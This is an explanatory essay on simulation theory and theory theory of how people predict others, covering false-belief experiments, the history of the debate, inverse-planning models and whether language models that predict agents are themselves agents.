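# Simulation theory and whether predicting an agent means running one

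## Two ways to predict a person

Simulation theory is the view in philosophy and psychology that people work out what another person thinks, wants and will do mainly by using their own minds as a working model of that person. The rival view, theory theory, is that they do so mainly by applying a body of knowledge about how minds work, most of which they can use but not state.

Suppose you want to predict your opponent's next move in a chess game. You can imagine yourself in her position, with her pieces and her plan, and decide what you would do. *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) uses this case to introduce the simulationist idea. Alternatively, you can apply what you know about players like her. If you know that she trades queens whenever she is ahead, and she is ahead now, you can predict that she will trade queens.

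Real chess players use both methods. *Strategy and Sociability* (2022), an article on competitive chess, quotes a player trying to imagine what his opponent "is going to conclude", and also describes high-level tournament players searching computer databases for an opponent's stylistic preferences. One of them had gone through his opponent's past games before they played, and called him very predictable. Chess may even go with some skill at taking another's viewpoint. *Secret of the Masters* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that 15 experienced players aged 11 and 12 did better than 15 children without chess training at a task that involved judging what a figure on a screen could see. This is weak evidence, because the groups were small and there is no way to tell whether chess trains the skill or attracts children who already have it. A theory theorist can also accept that people take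 up other viewpoints, since the dispute is over what happens in the head when they do.

Philosophers use the term "mindreading" for the ability to work out what another person believes, wants, feels or will do. If you know that Steve wants a banana and believes there are none at home but some at the local shop, you can explain why he has just gone out, predict where he is heading, and meet him there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) sets out the usual account, on which a mindreader has to ascribe attitudes such as belief and desire, ascribe a content to each (he believes *that the shop has bananas*), and have some grasp of how the attitudes relate to one another. Theory theorists and simulation theorists largely agree that people can do this, but disagree about how they do it.

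The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, critics of simulation theory, illustrate the disagreement with a still useful analogy in *Folk Psychology* (1992). An engineer who wants to know how a new plane will behave at a certain speed can calculate it from the specifications and a textbook of aerodynamics, or she can build a model, put it in a wind tunnel and watch. She needs a little theory for the wind tunnel too, since she has to know which features of the plane to copy, but she learns most of what she wants to know by watching the model.

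Now suppose she has neither paper nor tunnel and must make the prediction in her head. She can memorise the textbook. But imagining the model in the tunnel won't help her unless she already knows a good deal about how planes behave, because she has no real model to observe. Simulation theory rests on the fact that a person predicting someone else does have a real human mind to use, her own. She can give it the other person's situation and see what it decides, without acting on the decision. As simulation theorists like to put it, we need no store of information about what makes people tick, since "we just do the ticking for them".

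### Beliefs and desires as causes

Both camps start from roughly the same picture of a person, which Stich and Nichols sketch and admit is oversimplified. A person has many beliefs, some from perception and some from inference. She also has desires, some from the state of her body (thirst) and some from her own planning (wanting to go to the kitchen to get a drink). A decision-making system turns her beliefs and desires into a decision, and other mechanisms turn the decision into movement. On this picture, beliefs and desires are inner states that jointly cause action. For example, your chess opponent wants to win your bishop and believes that nothing defends it, so she takes it. If she had noticed the rook behind it, the same desire would have led to a different move.

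The player acts on what she believes about the position, even if she is mistaken. If the rook defends the bishop and she has missed it, she will still take the bishop, and someone who reasons from the true position will predict the wrong move.

Theory theorists hold that the predictor has a description of this causal arrangement and reasons from it. Simulation theorists hold that the predictor, being a person, has such an arrangement herself and reuses it to predict others. Some theory theorists follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in not taking the inner causes literally. They treat talk of beliefs and desires as a quick way to predict behaviour, without committing to particular items in the head. This position is harder to overlook when the target is a machine than when it is a human.

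### The false-belief task

In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published a test of whether a child can predict what someone with a false belief will do. In its classic form, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The child is asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. The right answer is the cupboard, and to give it the child must set aside her own knowledge that the chocolate is in the drawer.

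Wimmer and Perner told children two such stories. According to their abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces, none of the children aged three to four pointed to the right place in both, against 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Forgetting explains little of the failure, since the four- to six-year-olds who went wrong had forgotten the object's first location in only about a fifth of cases. Children who got Maxi's search right also correctly answered, 85% of the time and regardless of age, where he would send a rival he meant to deceive and a friend he meant to help.

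Psychologists have since run dozens of versions. In the best known, a puppet called Sally leaves a toy in one place and another puppet, Anne, moves it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* reports that children succeed at around age four on tasks that ask them a direct question. Most three-year-olds who fail name the place where the toy really is.

Any account of mindreading has to explain why children make that error and why they later stop, and each camp can. Simulation theorists say the child decides what she would do in Maxi's place but has not yet learned to swap her own belief for his, so she predicts his action from what she herself knows. Theory theorists offer at least two explanations. One is that the three-year-old's theory of mind lacks the idea that a belief can misrepresent the world, and that she acquires this idea at about four, much as a scientist replaces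 a theory that keeps failing. The psychologist Alan Leslie defends another, that she already has the concept of belief but assumes by default that beliefs are true and cannot yet suppress that default.

Findings about autism have also been explained in two ways. In a 1985 experiment described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 85% of typically developing four-year-olds and 86% of children with Down syndrome passed the Sally task, but only 20% of autistic children did, though they were older and had higher measured intelligence than the children with Down syndrome. The experimenters, Leslie among them, took this as a sign of damage to a mechanism specialised for thinking about minds. But autistic children also tend to engage in less spontaneous pretend play. According to the 2009 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on simulation theory, simulation theorists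 connect this to the Sally result, because they think the task requires a child to pretend to believe what Sally believes.

Researchers disagree about whether children begin to understand false beliefs at four. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010), in *False-belief understanding in infants*, reviewed experiments that record only children's spontaneous responses, without asking them questions. They concluded that infants can attribute false beliefs in their second year, a conclusion that remains disputed. By contrast, researchers at Arizona State University argued that children do not reliably understand false beliefs until six or seven, according to Medical Xpress' *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs* (2021). The Arizona State researchers added a third box to the test. Maxi leaves his chocolate in the blue box, his mother moves it to the green one, and the red one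 stays empty. SciTechDaily reports that young children then choose blue half the time and red half the time.

A child who imagined having last seen the chocolate where Maxi did, and decided from there where to look, would say blue every time. Guessing between the empty boxes looks more like following a crude rule that someone who did not see the move will get it wrong. If the finding holds up, some children who pass the standard two-box test are neither simulating Maxi's belief nor applying a proper theory of belief, so a correct prediction is weak evidence about the method behind it.

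### From Hume to 1986

The idea that we understand others through ourselves is much older than the experiments. In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that "the minds of men are mirrors to one another". *The Strength of Hume's "Weak" Sympathy* (Cunningham, 2004) describes Hume's sympathy as a mental mechanism by which one being "can come to share the psychological states of another". *The self & sympathy*, from AdamSmithWorks, quotes a passage that compares people to strings "equally wound up", so that motion passes from one to the next without anyone trying.

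Hume's friend Adam Smith gave the imagination a larger role. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith wrote that we have no direct experience of what others feel and can form an idea of it only "by conceiving what we ourselves should feel in the like situation". His example was a brother on the rack, whose suffering we can grasp only by imagining ourselves in his place. In 1903 the German philosopher Theodor Lipps took up a related theme under the name *Einfühlung*, "feeling into", which is translated as empathy. Later simulation theorists have claimed Hume, Smith and Lipps as forerunners, though the contagion Hume described and the deliberate imagining Smith described are rather different processes, and evidence for one need not be evidence for the other.

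By the 1980s the prevailing view was theory theory. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars had suggested in 1956 that our grasp of thoughts as inner episodes is fundamentally theoretical, and cognitive scientists had come to explain most human abilities, from grammar to arithmetic, by stored bodies of tacit knowledge. In 1986 two philosophers independently rejected this view. Heal's *Replication and Functionalism* (reprinted in 2003) objected to a model on which we view other people "as we view stars, clouds or geological formations", as complicated objects whose insides we can only guess at. It argued that we instead replicate the other person's thinking. Robert Gordon's "Folk Psychology as Simulation" proposed that we run our own decision-making on pretend inputs, and applied the idea to the false-belief findings. Gordon argued partly from economy. As he later put it in *Simulation, Predictive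 Coding, and the Shared World*, a system has little reason to acquire and store a general theory of systems like itself when it could use itself as a stand-in.

Gordon also drew on the testimony of chess and bridge players, according to reading notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. Such testimony is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Stich and Nichols observe, a player who reports imagining his opponent's view could be guided by a tacit theory without knowing it.

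The dispute also bore on whether beliefs and desires exist. Philosophers known as eliminativists had been arguing that they do not, because the everyday theory that posits them is false, much as the theory that posited witches was. If ordinary mindreading uses no theory, then it has no theory to be false, and the argument loses its main premise. Partly for that reason, the dispute grew fast and drew in people with quite different positive views. Davies (1994) remarked that the friends of mental simulation "are united by what they oppose".

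### Predictors made of text

The predictors so far have been people, but language models also make predictions. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. It takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In the main phase of training, developers run it on an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people. At each position, the network receives a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.69 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

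The training procedure doesn't refer to minds, but people wrote the text, and what people write depends on what they believe and want. If Maxi comes back for his chocolate in a story and the author sends him to the cupboard, a network that put most of its probability on the drawer incurs a high loss. The same applies to the record of a chess game, where the next token is a player's next move. Training therefore favours whatever internal computation gets such cases right. That computation might be organised like the character's own reasoning, or it might be a body of stored regularities about people, or a shallow trick like the rule young children seem to use to pass the two-box test.

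After this phase, a network will continue almost any text in almost any voice. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant. They show it example conversations, which it learns to continue by the same method as before. They also have it produce its own answers, score them using human judgement, another model's judgement or an automatic check (such as whether a program runs), and adjust the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. This scoring rewards text that gets a result, whereas the earlier training rewarded matching text someone had already written. The resulting assistant has a fairly steady character, says "I", and may carry out long tasks with software tools, so readers naturally wonder whose mind, if anyone's, they are dealing with.

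Whether predicting an agent means running one involves two questions, and the evidence on each is different. The first is whether the predictor goes through a process organised like the target's own deciding or feeling. The second is whether the predictor is itself an agent with its own goals. The debate in psychology rarely had to separate them, because a human predictor is an agent whichever way she predicts. A chess player who studies her opponent's old games wants to win just as much as one who imagines being in his position. Other predictors need not be agents. A wind tunnel contains a working model of a plane but has no goals, and a table of chess opening statistics has no goals and doesn't model the player's thinking. A language model that reproduced a swindler's reasoning to finish a crime novel would not acquire the goal of swindling the reader by doing so, and one that did pursue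 goals might still predict its users from statistics alone.

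## Simulation theory: using one's own mind as the model

Simulation theorists think that a person predicting someone else usually runs something like that person. Robert Gordon gave an example in 1986, which Davies (1994) quotes in *The Mental Simulation Debate*. Suppose you want to know what you would do if you heard footsteps in the basement right now. You imagine the sound and decide what to do, perhaps lock the door and ring the police, rather than look up a generalisation about yourself.

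Very little of this is pretence. You make up the footsteps, but your belief that such a sound would be unlikely without an intruder is real, and so is your horror of intruders. Gordon claims that you reach the feigned decision the way you reach real ones. To predict someone else, you do the same but make what he calls "adjustments for relevant differences".

### The off-line routine

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, who did much to make the theory prominent, turned this exercise into a definite procedure:

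1. Pretend to have the beliefs and desires that you think the target has.
2. Feed these pretend states into the mechanism you use to make your own decisions.
3. Let the mechanism run, without acting on the result, until it yields a pretend decision.
4. Attribute that decision to the target.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the procedure with a man called Frank, who is standing outside the Central Café. He wants a beer and believes the café sells it, so he decides to go in and does. You are somewhere else and don't want a beer, but you can imagine standing there and wanting one. Your own decision mechanism will then produce an imagined decision to enter. The mechanism is running "off-line", meaning that its inputs are pretend and its decision doesn't lead you to act.

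Davies reports that Goldman also argued that a simulation will give the right answer if predictor and target start from the same (or matching) states and the same process drives both, since they will then end in the same state. The predictor does not need to know what the process is. Similarly, two pocket calculators of the same make give the same answer when you press the same keys, though neither contains a description of the other. A simulation can therefore fail because the pretend inputs do not match the target's real states, or because the two minds work differently on the matter.

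Adjusting for a difference of opinion takes some effort. If you find candidate A the obvious choice in an election and have to predict how an acquaintance will vote, you first imagine voting, and choose A. Then you recall things he has said, how he dresses and what he eats, and try to take on his outlook as an actor takes on a part, until candidate B begins to look like the natural choice. You also have to keep your own preference for A out of the pretend decision, and simulation theorists expect people to fail at this fairly often.

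Many everyday predictions don't single out one action. You may not know which move your chess opponent will make but still be sure that she won't give away her queen. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry suggests that people often imagine themselves in the other person's situation only until some actions look attractive and others don't, without deciding on one. They would then be surprised only by an unattractive action.

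### Working backwards from behaviour

Often the predictor sees what someone did and wants to know why, and the simulationist method is to generate and test. She guesses the person's beliefs and desires, runs the guess through her own decision mechanism off-line, and compares the resulting action with the one she saw. If they match, she attributes those beliefs and desires to the person; otherwise she changes the guess and tries again. In 1986 Gordon called this "hypothetico-practical" inference. The simulator acts on the hypothesis, normally without letting the action show, rather than deducing consequences from it as a scientist does.

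Gordon argues that people explain others by starting from their own beliefs and desires and changing them only as needed. If they set all of these aside, they would lose useful information, but if they never changed any, they couldn't understand anyone who differs from them. In one of his examples, a man walking ahead of you steps to one side, and you want to know why. You believe that there is a puddle in his path and that getting wet is unpleasant, which explains his step without any changes. If he walks straight into the puddle instead, your first attempt fails. You then notice that he is looking at his phone, remove the puddle from the facts you are planning from, and get the right result.

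Gordon compares this to video compression. Successive frames of a film are nearly always very similar, so it is efficient to treat each frame as a prediction of the next and store only the differences.

A good starting point matters because many explanations can fit the same behaviour. A man who steps around a puddle might want dry feet, or he might believe the puddle is acid and want to keep his shoes. In a survey of the debate, the philosopher Adam Morton remarks that the combinations of belief and desire that fit a person's past behaviour are usually too many to manage. He thinks the natural remedy is to take your own beliefs and desires as a first approximation.

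In psychology, "inverse planning" means inferring a person's goals and beliefs by asking which ones would make their actions sensible. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, who built influential computer models of how people do this, thought of the observer as working backwards through a theory of planning. But as Gordon points out, they acknowledged that their data would fit equally well if the observer worked backwards through her own planning process. So the success of such models does not favour simulation over theory.

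### Four versions

Goldman treats simulation theory as a hypothesis in cognitive science, to which philosophers contribute theoretical structures and experimenters contribute data. In his version, mindreading requires the predictor to produce a pretend state, notice it in herself by introspection, recognise what kind of state it is, and judge that the other person is in it. He says people do this "often" but has declined to be more precise, which makes his claim that simulation is central to mindreading hard to refute.

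Goldman also distinguishes two levels of simulation. High-level simulation is typically conscious and voluntary, and you can do it without perceiving the other person, as when you lie in bed working out what tomorrow's opponent will do. He thinks a single faculty, imagination, directs it and recruits other systems as needed, such as the visual system for a mental picture. Low-level simulation is typically automatic, unconscious and triggered by perception. Goldman's examples are mirror mechanisms, which become active both when a person undergoes something, such as a movement or a pain, and when she perceives a sign that someone else is undergoing it.

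Gordon rejects both introspection and the inference from oneself to the other person. In his version, you shift your whole point of view, so that within the pretence "I" refers to the other person. You do not work out what you would do and conclude that she will do the same. To find out whether she believes something, you ask from her point of view whether it is so. Suppose your chess opponent has not noticed the rook that defends your bishop. You imagine the board as she sees it, without the rook, and ask whether anything defends the bishop. Nothing does, so she believes the bishop is undefended.

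Since this doesn't require classifying mental states, Gordon can allow that people represent each other's minds without applying concepts such as belief. He also thinks we mostly explain actions by facts about the world. We say the man stepped aside because there was a puddle, and mention what he believed only if something has gone wrong, for example if there was no puddle. The idea that a decision mechanism runs off-line is less important to Gordon than to Goldman. According to Davies, Gordon calls it an "ancillary hypothesis", though a very plausible one.

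Jane Heal's version applies best to intellectual problems. To predict what someone will say when asked for the product of 120 and 13, you multiply the numbers yourself, without considering how people do arithmetic, and expect them to say 1,560. In *Understanding Other Minds from the Inside*, Heal (2000) describes simulation as "rethinking others' thoughts" and recreating their trains of reasoning. She holds that simulation must have a substantial role in how people understand one another, and that this is an a priori truth, one we can know without experiments.

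This is a surprising thing to claim about psychology, and her reason for it comes out in a thought experiment about hearts. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, imagines that you could disconnect your heart from its normal work and feed it pretend inputs, in order to predict how another person's heart will respond to three flights of stairs. Each feature of your heart, such as its size or the resilience of its muscle, would affect your predictions exactly as a statement in a good theory of hearts would. On the usual definition of tacit knowledge, she argues, you would therefore count as having a tacit theory of the heart. The same goes for a mind that you can disconnect and consult. If she is right, discovering an off-line decision mechanism in the brain would not refute theory theory unless the two sides first agreed on a narrower definition of "theory". (Daniel Dennett had earlier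 argued, on different grounds, that simulation collapses into theorising.)

Heal therefore focuses the dispute on theory theorists' assumption that knowing about bank rates is separate from knowing about people's thoughts about bank rates. She rejects this assumption because she takes the ability to think about someone's thoughts to be an extension of the ability to think about the subject of those thoughts. Her view is plausible for arithmetic and bank rates, but a claim about how these abilities are related does not establish how a brain arrives at a prediction, so it leaves Goldman's question open.

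The philosophers Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft give the central role to what they call recreative imagination, the capacity to produce imagined counterparts of other mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that imagining something is much like believing it. If you imagine that Rome is in France, and you believe that people in France speak French, you will go on to imagine that people in Rome speak French, just as you would conclude that they do if you believed Rome was in France. Currie and Ravenscroft take this mixing of imagined and real beliefs as a reason to think that one mechanism handles both. They also accept that some mindreading involves no simulation. If you know that Jimmy is happy every time he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, you can infer by logic alone that he is happy.

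### The arguments from economy and relevance

Gordon argues from economy that a predictor who can use herself as a stand-in has little need of a stored body of psychological knowledge. This argument also has an evolutionary form. New mental mechanisms are hard to evolve and take resources to maintain, so an existing one may well have gained a second use.

This is a reason to look for simulation, but it is weak evidence that simulation occurs. Evolution does not always find the design that uses the fewest resources. Simulation also takes extra work, since the predictor must keep her real preferences from affecting the pretend decision.

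The argument from relevance is stronger. Morton describes someone who wants a small cup of coffee and has enough coins for a machine that sells only large ones. She might buy a large cup and drink half, buy one and sell half to a stranger, or wait for someone else to buy one and offer to pay for half. Her beliefs and desires would justify any of these and indefinitely many other plans, so you could not predict her choice using only the principle that people do what they believe will get them what they want. Yet we usually feel sure which lines of thought people will follow, and we are often right. Morton explains this by proposing that we expect other people to reason in the way that seems natural to us.

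Adding more rules to the theory would not help much. Most people would accept that runners avoid puddles, but that rule doesn't settle whether a sprinter in a hundred-metre race will run around a puddle on the track, and lose time, or straight through it. Gordon says that he has no rule for this. He weighs his own dislike of wet feet against his own wish to win, and the answer depends on whether he imagines a practice run or a real race. A rule that covered practice runs would have further exceptions, such as an injured sprinter or new shoes, which you would recognise when you met them but could not have listed beforehand. Simulationists conclude that we have no theory "complete enough to underpin all our competence with psychological notions" (Heal 2003, *Simulation, Theory and Content*).

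This argument gives good reason to think that predictors draw on their own sense of what matters in a situation, because nobody has been able to write that sense down. But a theory theorist need not claim that anyone could. Heal notes that Stich and Nichols are willing to count a module with no sentences or rules as a theory, provided that it stores the information on which prediction depends. Such a module might store a great deal that is hard to list. A theory theorist can also accept the best part of the argument and say that we use our own reasoning to work out what follows from a belief, and a theory for the rest.

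### Evidence that minds reuse their mechanisms

Simulation theory requires that a mechanism with one job can also do another. The best evidence of this comes from visual imagery. When people picture something, they use some of the brain areas involved in seeing, and their eyes move roughly as if they were looking at the scene. Picturing and seeing also show the same facilitations, constraints and illusions, and some patients systematically mistake their mental images for things they see.

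The most striking evidence comes from patients with left neglect, who after brain damage fail to notice the left half of what is in front of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bisiach and Luzzatti found in 1978 that such patients also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine. That would be odd if people imagined scenes by consulting stored knowledge about what things look like. However, neurologists usually regard neglect as a disorder of attention, so the mechanism that seeing and imagining share in these patients may be one that directs attention rather than vision itself.

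Together, these findings make it very likely that people reuse parts of the visual system to imagine. The claim that they reuse their decision mechanism to imagine deciding goes further, and the claim that they predict others this way goes further still. The encyclopedia article concedes that there is little direct evidence even that imagined beliefs come from the mechanism that produces real ones. Goldman points out that remembering one's past, imagining one's future, finding one's way and taking another person's perspective all involve the same core network of brain regions. This fits his idea that imagination directs them all, but it is only suggestive because the same regions can carry out different processes.

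The best-known evidence for low-level simulation comes from monkeys. In the early 1990s, a team in Parma under the neuroscientist Giacomo Rizzolatti was recording from single neurons in a part of a macaque's brain that helps plan movements. Between trials, the monkey sat still and watched an experimenter set out the next object. Some neurons that fired when the monkey grasped things also fired when it saw the experimenter do so. Later work suggested that human brains contain something similar.

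Simulation theorists argued that the observer was recreating the intention behind the movement. But the recordings show only that the firing accompanies the sight of an action. The firing might instead come after the observer has understood what the other is trying to do, and serve to anticipate the next movement, as the philosopher Pierre Jacob has proposed. According to the encyclopedia's 2017 revision, no one had disrupted the circuit to see whether the monkey still understands what others are doing. Goldman himself relies more on the mirroring of emotions.

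### What the predictor must already know

The off-line routine begins with pretend inputs, and critics object that choosing them already takes knowledge of the target. In Morton's example, a deer runs into the road in front of the car ahead of you. You can imagine yourself in that driver's seat, decide that you would brake hard and swerve left, and so start braking before his brake lights come on. But first you have to work out that he can see the deer, since it is nearer to him than to you, and that he may not know how close behind him you are. If you know that he hates deer enough to damage his car by hitting one, you also have to replace your own wish to avoid a collision with a wish for one.

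Simulation theorists can accept nearly all of this. The knowledge needed here is mostly about one driver and one road. It doesn't cover how a mind gets from beliefs and desires to a decision, and simulation theorists deny that anyone needs a theory of that step. The engineer with a wind tunnel has to know which features of the plane to copy, but she doesn't need a theory of how air flows around them. Often the predictor doesn't have to choose what to adjust either. Two people in the same street see the same puddle, so a predictor who makes no adjustment will usually be right.

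This reply is less convincing when the target thinks differently from the predictor. If you know that someone's arithmetic is eccentric, working out 120 times 13 correctly will not tell you what she will say. You have to adjust the result, which requires knowing something about how she reasons. Gordon suggests that people handle such differences by impersonation. He compares them to an actress who can slip into her Lady Macbeth at will because she has a ready-made set of adjustments for the part. He cites evidence that the amygdala, a brain structure involved in emotion, plays a role when people predict the responses of someone whose emotional disposition differs from theirs. This is what we would expect if people impersonate, but the amygdala may also be involved when they think hard about someone else's fear. Impersonation also requires knowledge about the target, just as an actress has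 to learn what Lady Macbeth is like.

Morton himself speculates that people combine simulation, a simple theory of what kinds of mental states there are, and what he calls a "how-to manual". The manual is a loose collection of generalisations and tricks about which kinds of simulation work for whom, some of them useful for only one person. Many philosophers on both sides now accept some such mixture but disagree about the proportions.

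Heal reserves simulation for thoughts that lead to one another by reasoning, such as wanting sushi, believing that a certain restaurant will deliver it, and deciding to ring the restaurant. If your friend has taken a drug and you want to know how it will affect her, there is no reasoning for you to repeat, so you have to know what the drug does to people. You could take the drug yourself, but that would not be mental simulation.

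## Theory theory: knowledge about minds

To predict how a drug will affect a friend, you need to know something about what the drug does to people. Theory theorists think that predicting what she will decide is the same general kind of task. In *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, Stich and Nichols allow that the theory of mind people use may contain some misinformation.

Someone can predict where Maxi will look for the chocolate from two principles, without imagining being him. The first is that a person who sees an object go into a place believes it is there until she learns otherwise. The second is that people do what they believe will get them what they want. Maxi wants the chocolate, saw it go into the cupboard, and was out when his mother moved it, so he will go to the cupboard.

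Theory theory explains well how people predict the behavior of those who differ from them. Someone who enjoys heights can predict that a friend with vertigo will refuse to step onto a glass floor, because she knows what vertigo does to people. If she relied on her own reaction, she would predict wrongly, and she would need the same knowledge to correct the prediction.

Some philosophers also think that concepts such as belief and desire are themselves theoretical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Lewis's view that "belief" and "desire" get their meaning from the commonplaces that connect them with each other and with action, much as "electron" gets its meaning from physics. Anyone who has the concept of belief would then already have a good part of the theory. The encyclopedia article objects that Lewis simply assumed that ordinary people think of mental states in terms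 of causes and effects. Even if he was right, someone could get her concept of belief from a theory and still predict people by simulating them.

### The child as scientist

The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman argue that children develop a theory of mind the way scientists develop theories. A child starts with a simple theory, gathers evidence by watching people, trying things out and listening to others, and revises the theory when it fails. Gopnik later preferred to reverse the comparison and describe scientists as big children.

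By about two, children understand that different people want different things, and that these desires affect how people feel. A two-year-old might therefore have the principle that people go after what they want and are pleased when they get it. This explains most of the behavior she sees in a day, but not why Maxi, who wants his chocolate, goes to the wrong place. To predict that, she needs a further principle, that people act on what they believe, even when they are mistaken. Gopnik and Wellman think children work this out for themselves at around four.

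Children continue to revise the theory after they can pass the false-belief test. According to the encyclopedia, they can still have trouble understanding how people acquire beliefs and what a false belief will lead someone to feel. We would expect this if they were still filling in a theory, but it would also fit a child who was slowly getting better at simulation.

Alvin Goldman objected that scientists working on one problem usually come up with different theories, whereas children all seem to arrive at the same one within a few years. Gopnik and Wellman could reply that children start from the same theory and have much the same evidence, since they all grow up among people. Psychologists have also mostly tested children in Western industrialised countries, so children may agree less than they seem to.

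### The inherited module

Alan Leslie and others think instead that children inherit a mechanism specialised for thinking about minds. Psychologists call such a mechanism a module. In the philosopher Jerry Fodor's classic description, a module deals with one subject and has no access to what the rest of the mind knows. For example, in a visual illusion, two lines can still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal. If children do inherit a module for thinking about minds, the concepts of belief and desire come with it, and experience only triggers and tunes it.

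Leslie's default principle, that people's beliefs are true, is a good first guess. In Maxi's case the module supplies two candidate beliefs, that the chocolate is in the drawer and that it is in the cupboard. A separate process has to suppress the first before the child can answer correctly, and young children are bad at holding back an obvious response.

This version can easily explain the disputed evidence that infants expect people to act on false beliefs. That evidence is a problem for Gopnik and Wellman's version, because a child who has to construct the concept of false belief at four should not be using it at fifteen months. The psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill propose a compromise in which people have two systems. The first develops early and is fast but limited, tracking something simpler than belief. The second develops later and tracks belief itself,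 and adults keep both.

A module also need not be innate. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes compares mindreading to literacy. Skilled readers have specialised machinery for print, but it can't have evolved for reading in prehistory, and children acquire it from their culture. If mindreading is like that, people in different cultures may have somewhat different theories of mind.

### Tacit grammar and tacit physics

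Stich and Nichols reply that the economy argument for simulation covers only half of what prediction requires. Any account of prediction needs a store of information about how people behave and a mechanism that applies the information to the case at hand. In simulation theory, the decision mechanism that everyone needs anyway serves as the store. But the theory must add machinery for running that mechanism off-line and treating its output as a prediction about someone else.

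Theory theorists must posit a store of knowledge about minds, but they need to add little to explain how people apply it. People can predict where a thrown ball will land, and they can't do this by simulating its decisions, because it makes none. They must have stored knowledge of how objects move, a naive physics, and a mechanism for applying it. With small changes, the same mechanism could apply a naive psychology. Stich and Nichols concluded that appeals to simplicity could not help either side much until someone produced working models to compare.

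Defenders of theory theory use grammar to answer two further objections. The first is that nobody can write down the principles of everyday psychology. But linguists had worked for three decades without completing a grammar of any natural language, although speakers recognise a badly formed sentence at once. The second is that children already treat behaviour as depending on beliefs and desires at two and a half, when they are too young to have acquired a complex theory. But children acquire grammar even faster, and children in the same community end up with much the same grammar despite hearing different samples of speech.

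The answer to the second objection helps Leslie more than Gopnik and Wellman, because Stich and Nichols find it implausible that a child learns psychology the way she learns history or chemistry. They suppose that natural selection supplied either the knowledge or a special way of acquiring it.

All this shows that people could have a tacit psychology, but not that they do. Grammar is also an imperfect example, because you can predict whether another English speaker will find a sentence odd by checking whether it sounds odd to you. This uses your tacit knowledge of English grammar and doesn't require a theory of English speakers.

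The fact that people often imagine themselves in someone else's position doesn't settle the matter either. Stich and Nichols point out that when people are asked how many windows their house has, almost all of them imagine walking from room to room and counting. The answer still has to come from stored knowledge of the house.

Some theory theorists drop the assumption that the stored knowledge consists of laws. The philosophers Heidi Maibom and Peter Godfrey-Smith suggest that people have a flexible model of how beliefs, desires and actions fit together, and fill it in differently from case to case. Their proposal makes it less surprising that nobody can list the rules, but it explains little about how the model produces a particular prediction.

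### Inverse planning

Seventeen years after Stich and Nichols asked for working models, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, described a model precise enough to give numerical results. It rests on the single principle that people act roughly efficiently to reach their goals, given what they believe. Liu and Spelke (2017) note that psychologists have long proposed that such a principle is central to how we understand others, and that children use it by age five. It is less clear whether infants start out with it.

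The model has a planner, a rule for noisy choice, and a rule for working backwards from actions to goals. The planner assigns a value to each action a person could take, given a goal. In a maze, where every step has a cost, the value of a step is minus the total cost of reaching the goal by a route that begins with that step. The noisy-choice rule then turns values into probabilities:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action under that goal)

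The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so you divide by the total over all available actions to make the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost always takes the best route.

Bayes' rule does the working backwards:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and the one before it is how likely a person with that goal would have been to act as she did.

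Suppose a woman stands in a corridor with goal A three steps to her left and goal B three steps to her right. You think she is equally likely to want either one, each step subtracts 1 from the value of her route, and β is 1. If she wants to reach A, going left has a value of −3. Going right has a value of −5, because she would take one step the wrong way and then four back. If she wants to reach B, the values are reversed.

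Under goal A, the probability that she goes left is exp(−3) ÷ (exp(−3) + exp(−5)), or about 0.88. Under goal B, it is about 0.12. So if you see her take one step left, the probability that her goal is A becomes about 0.88.

After that step the distances have changed, but the better direction is still ahead of the worse one by 2. The probabilities depend only on this difference, so they are the same as before. A second step left therefore has a probability of 0.88 under A and 0.12 under B. Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps gives about 0.776 under A and 0.014 under B, which makes A about 0.98 likely.

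To predict her third step, you average over the goals she might have. The chance that she goes left again is 0.982 × 0.881 + 0.018 × 0.119, or about 0.87. Further steps to the left can't raise this above 0.881, because even a person who wants A sometimes goes the wrong way when β is 1.

### How closely the model matched people

Baker and colleagues tested several versions of the model against the judgments of people watching a dot move around a room with a wall in it. They told participants that the dot was an intelligent alien. In the first experiment, 16 people saw the animation stop partway and rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each of three marked goals. In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths and judged which of two routes the alien would take from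 a new starting point.

The table gives the correlation between each version's predictions and the participants' average ratings, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Task | One fixed goal | Goal can change | Possible stop on the way | Last move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judging an earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
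| Predicting a new route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The best version in each experiment matched people very closely, but the corridor example uses the version with one fixed goal, which did worst. If someone walks towards A and then turns round, that version can only treat the turn as noise, while people readily conclude she has changed her mind. In the third experiment, it always favoured the most direct route, even after the alien had repeatedly made a detour through the same spot.

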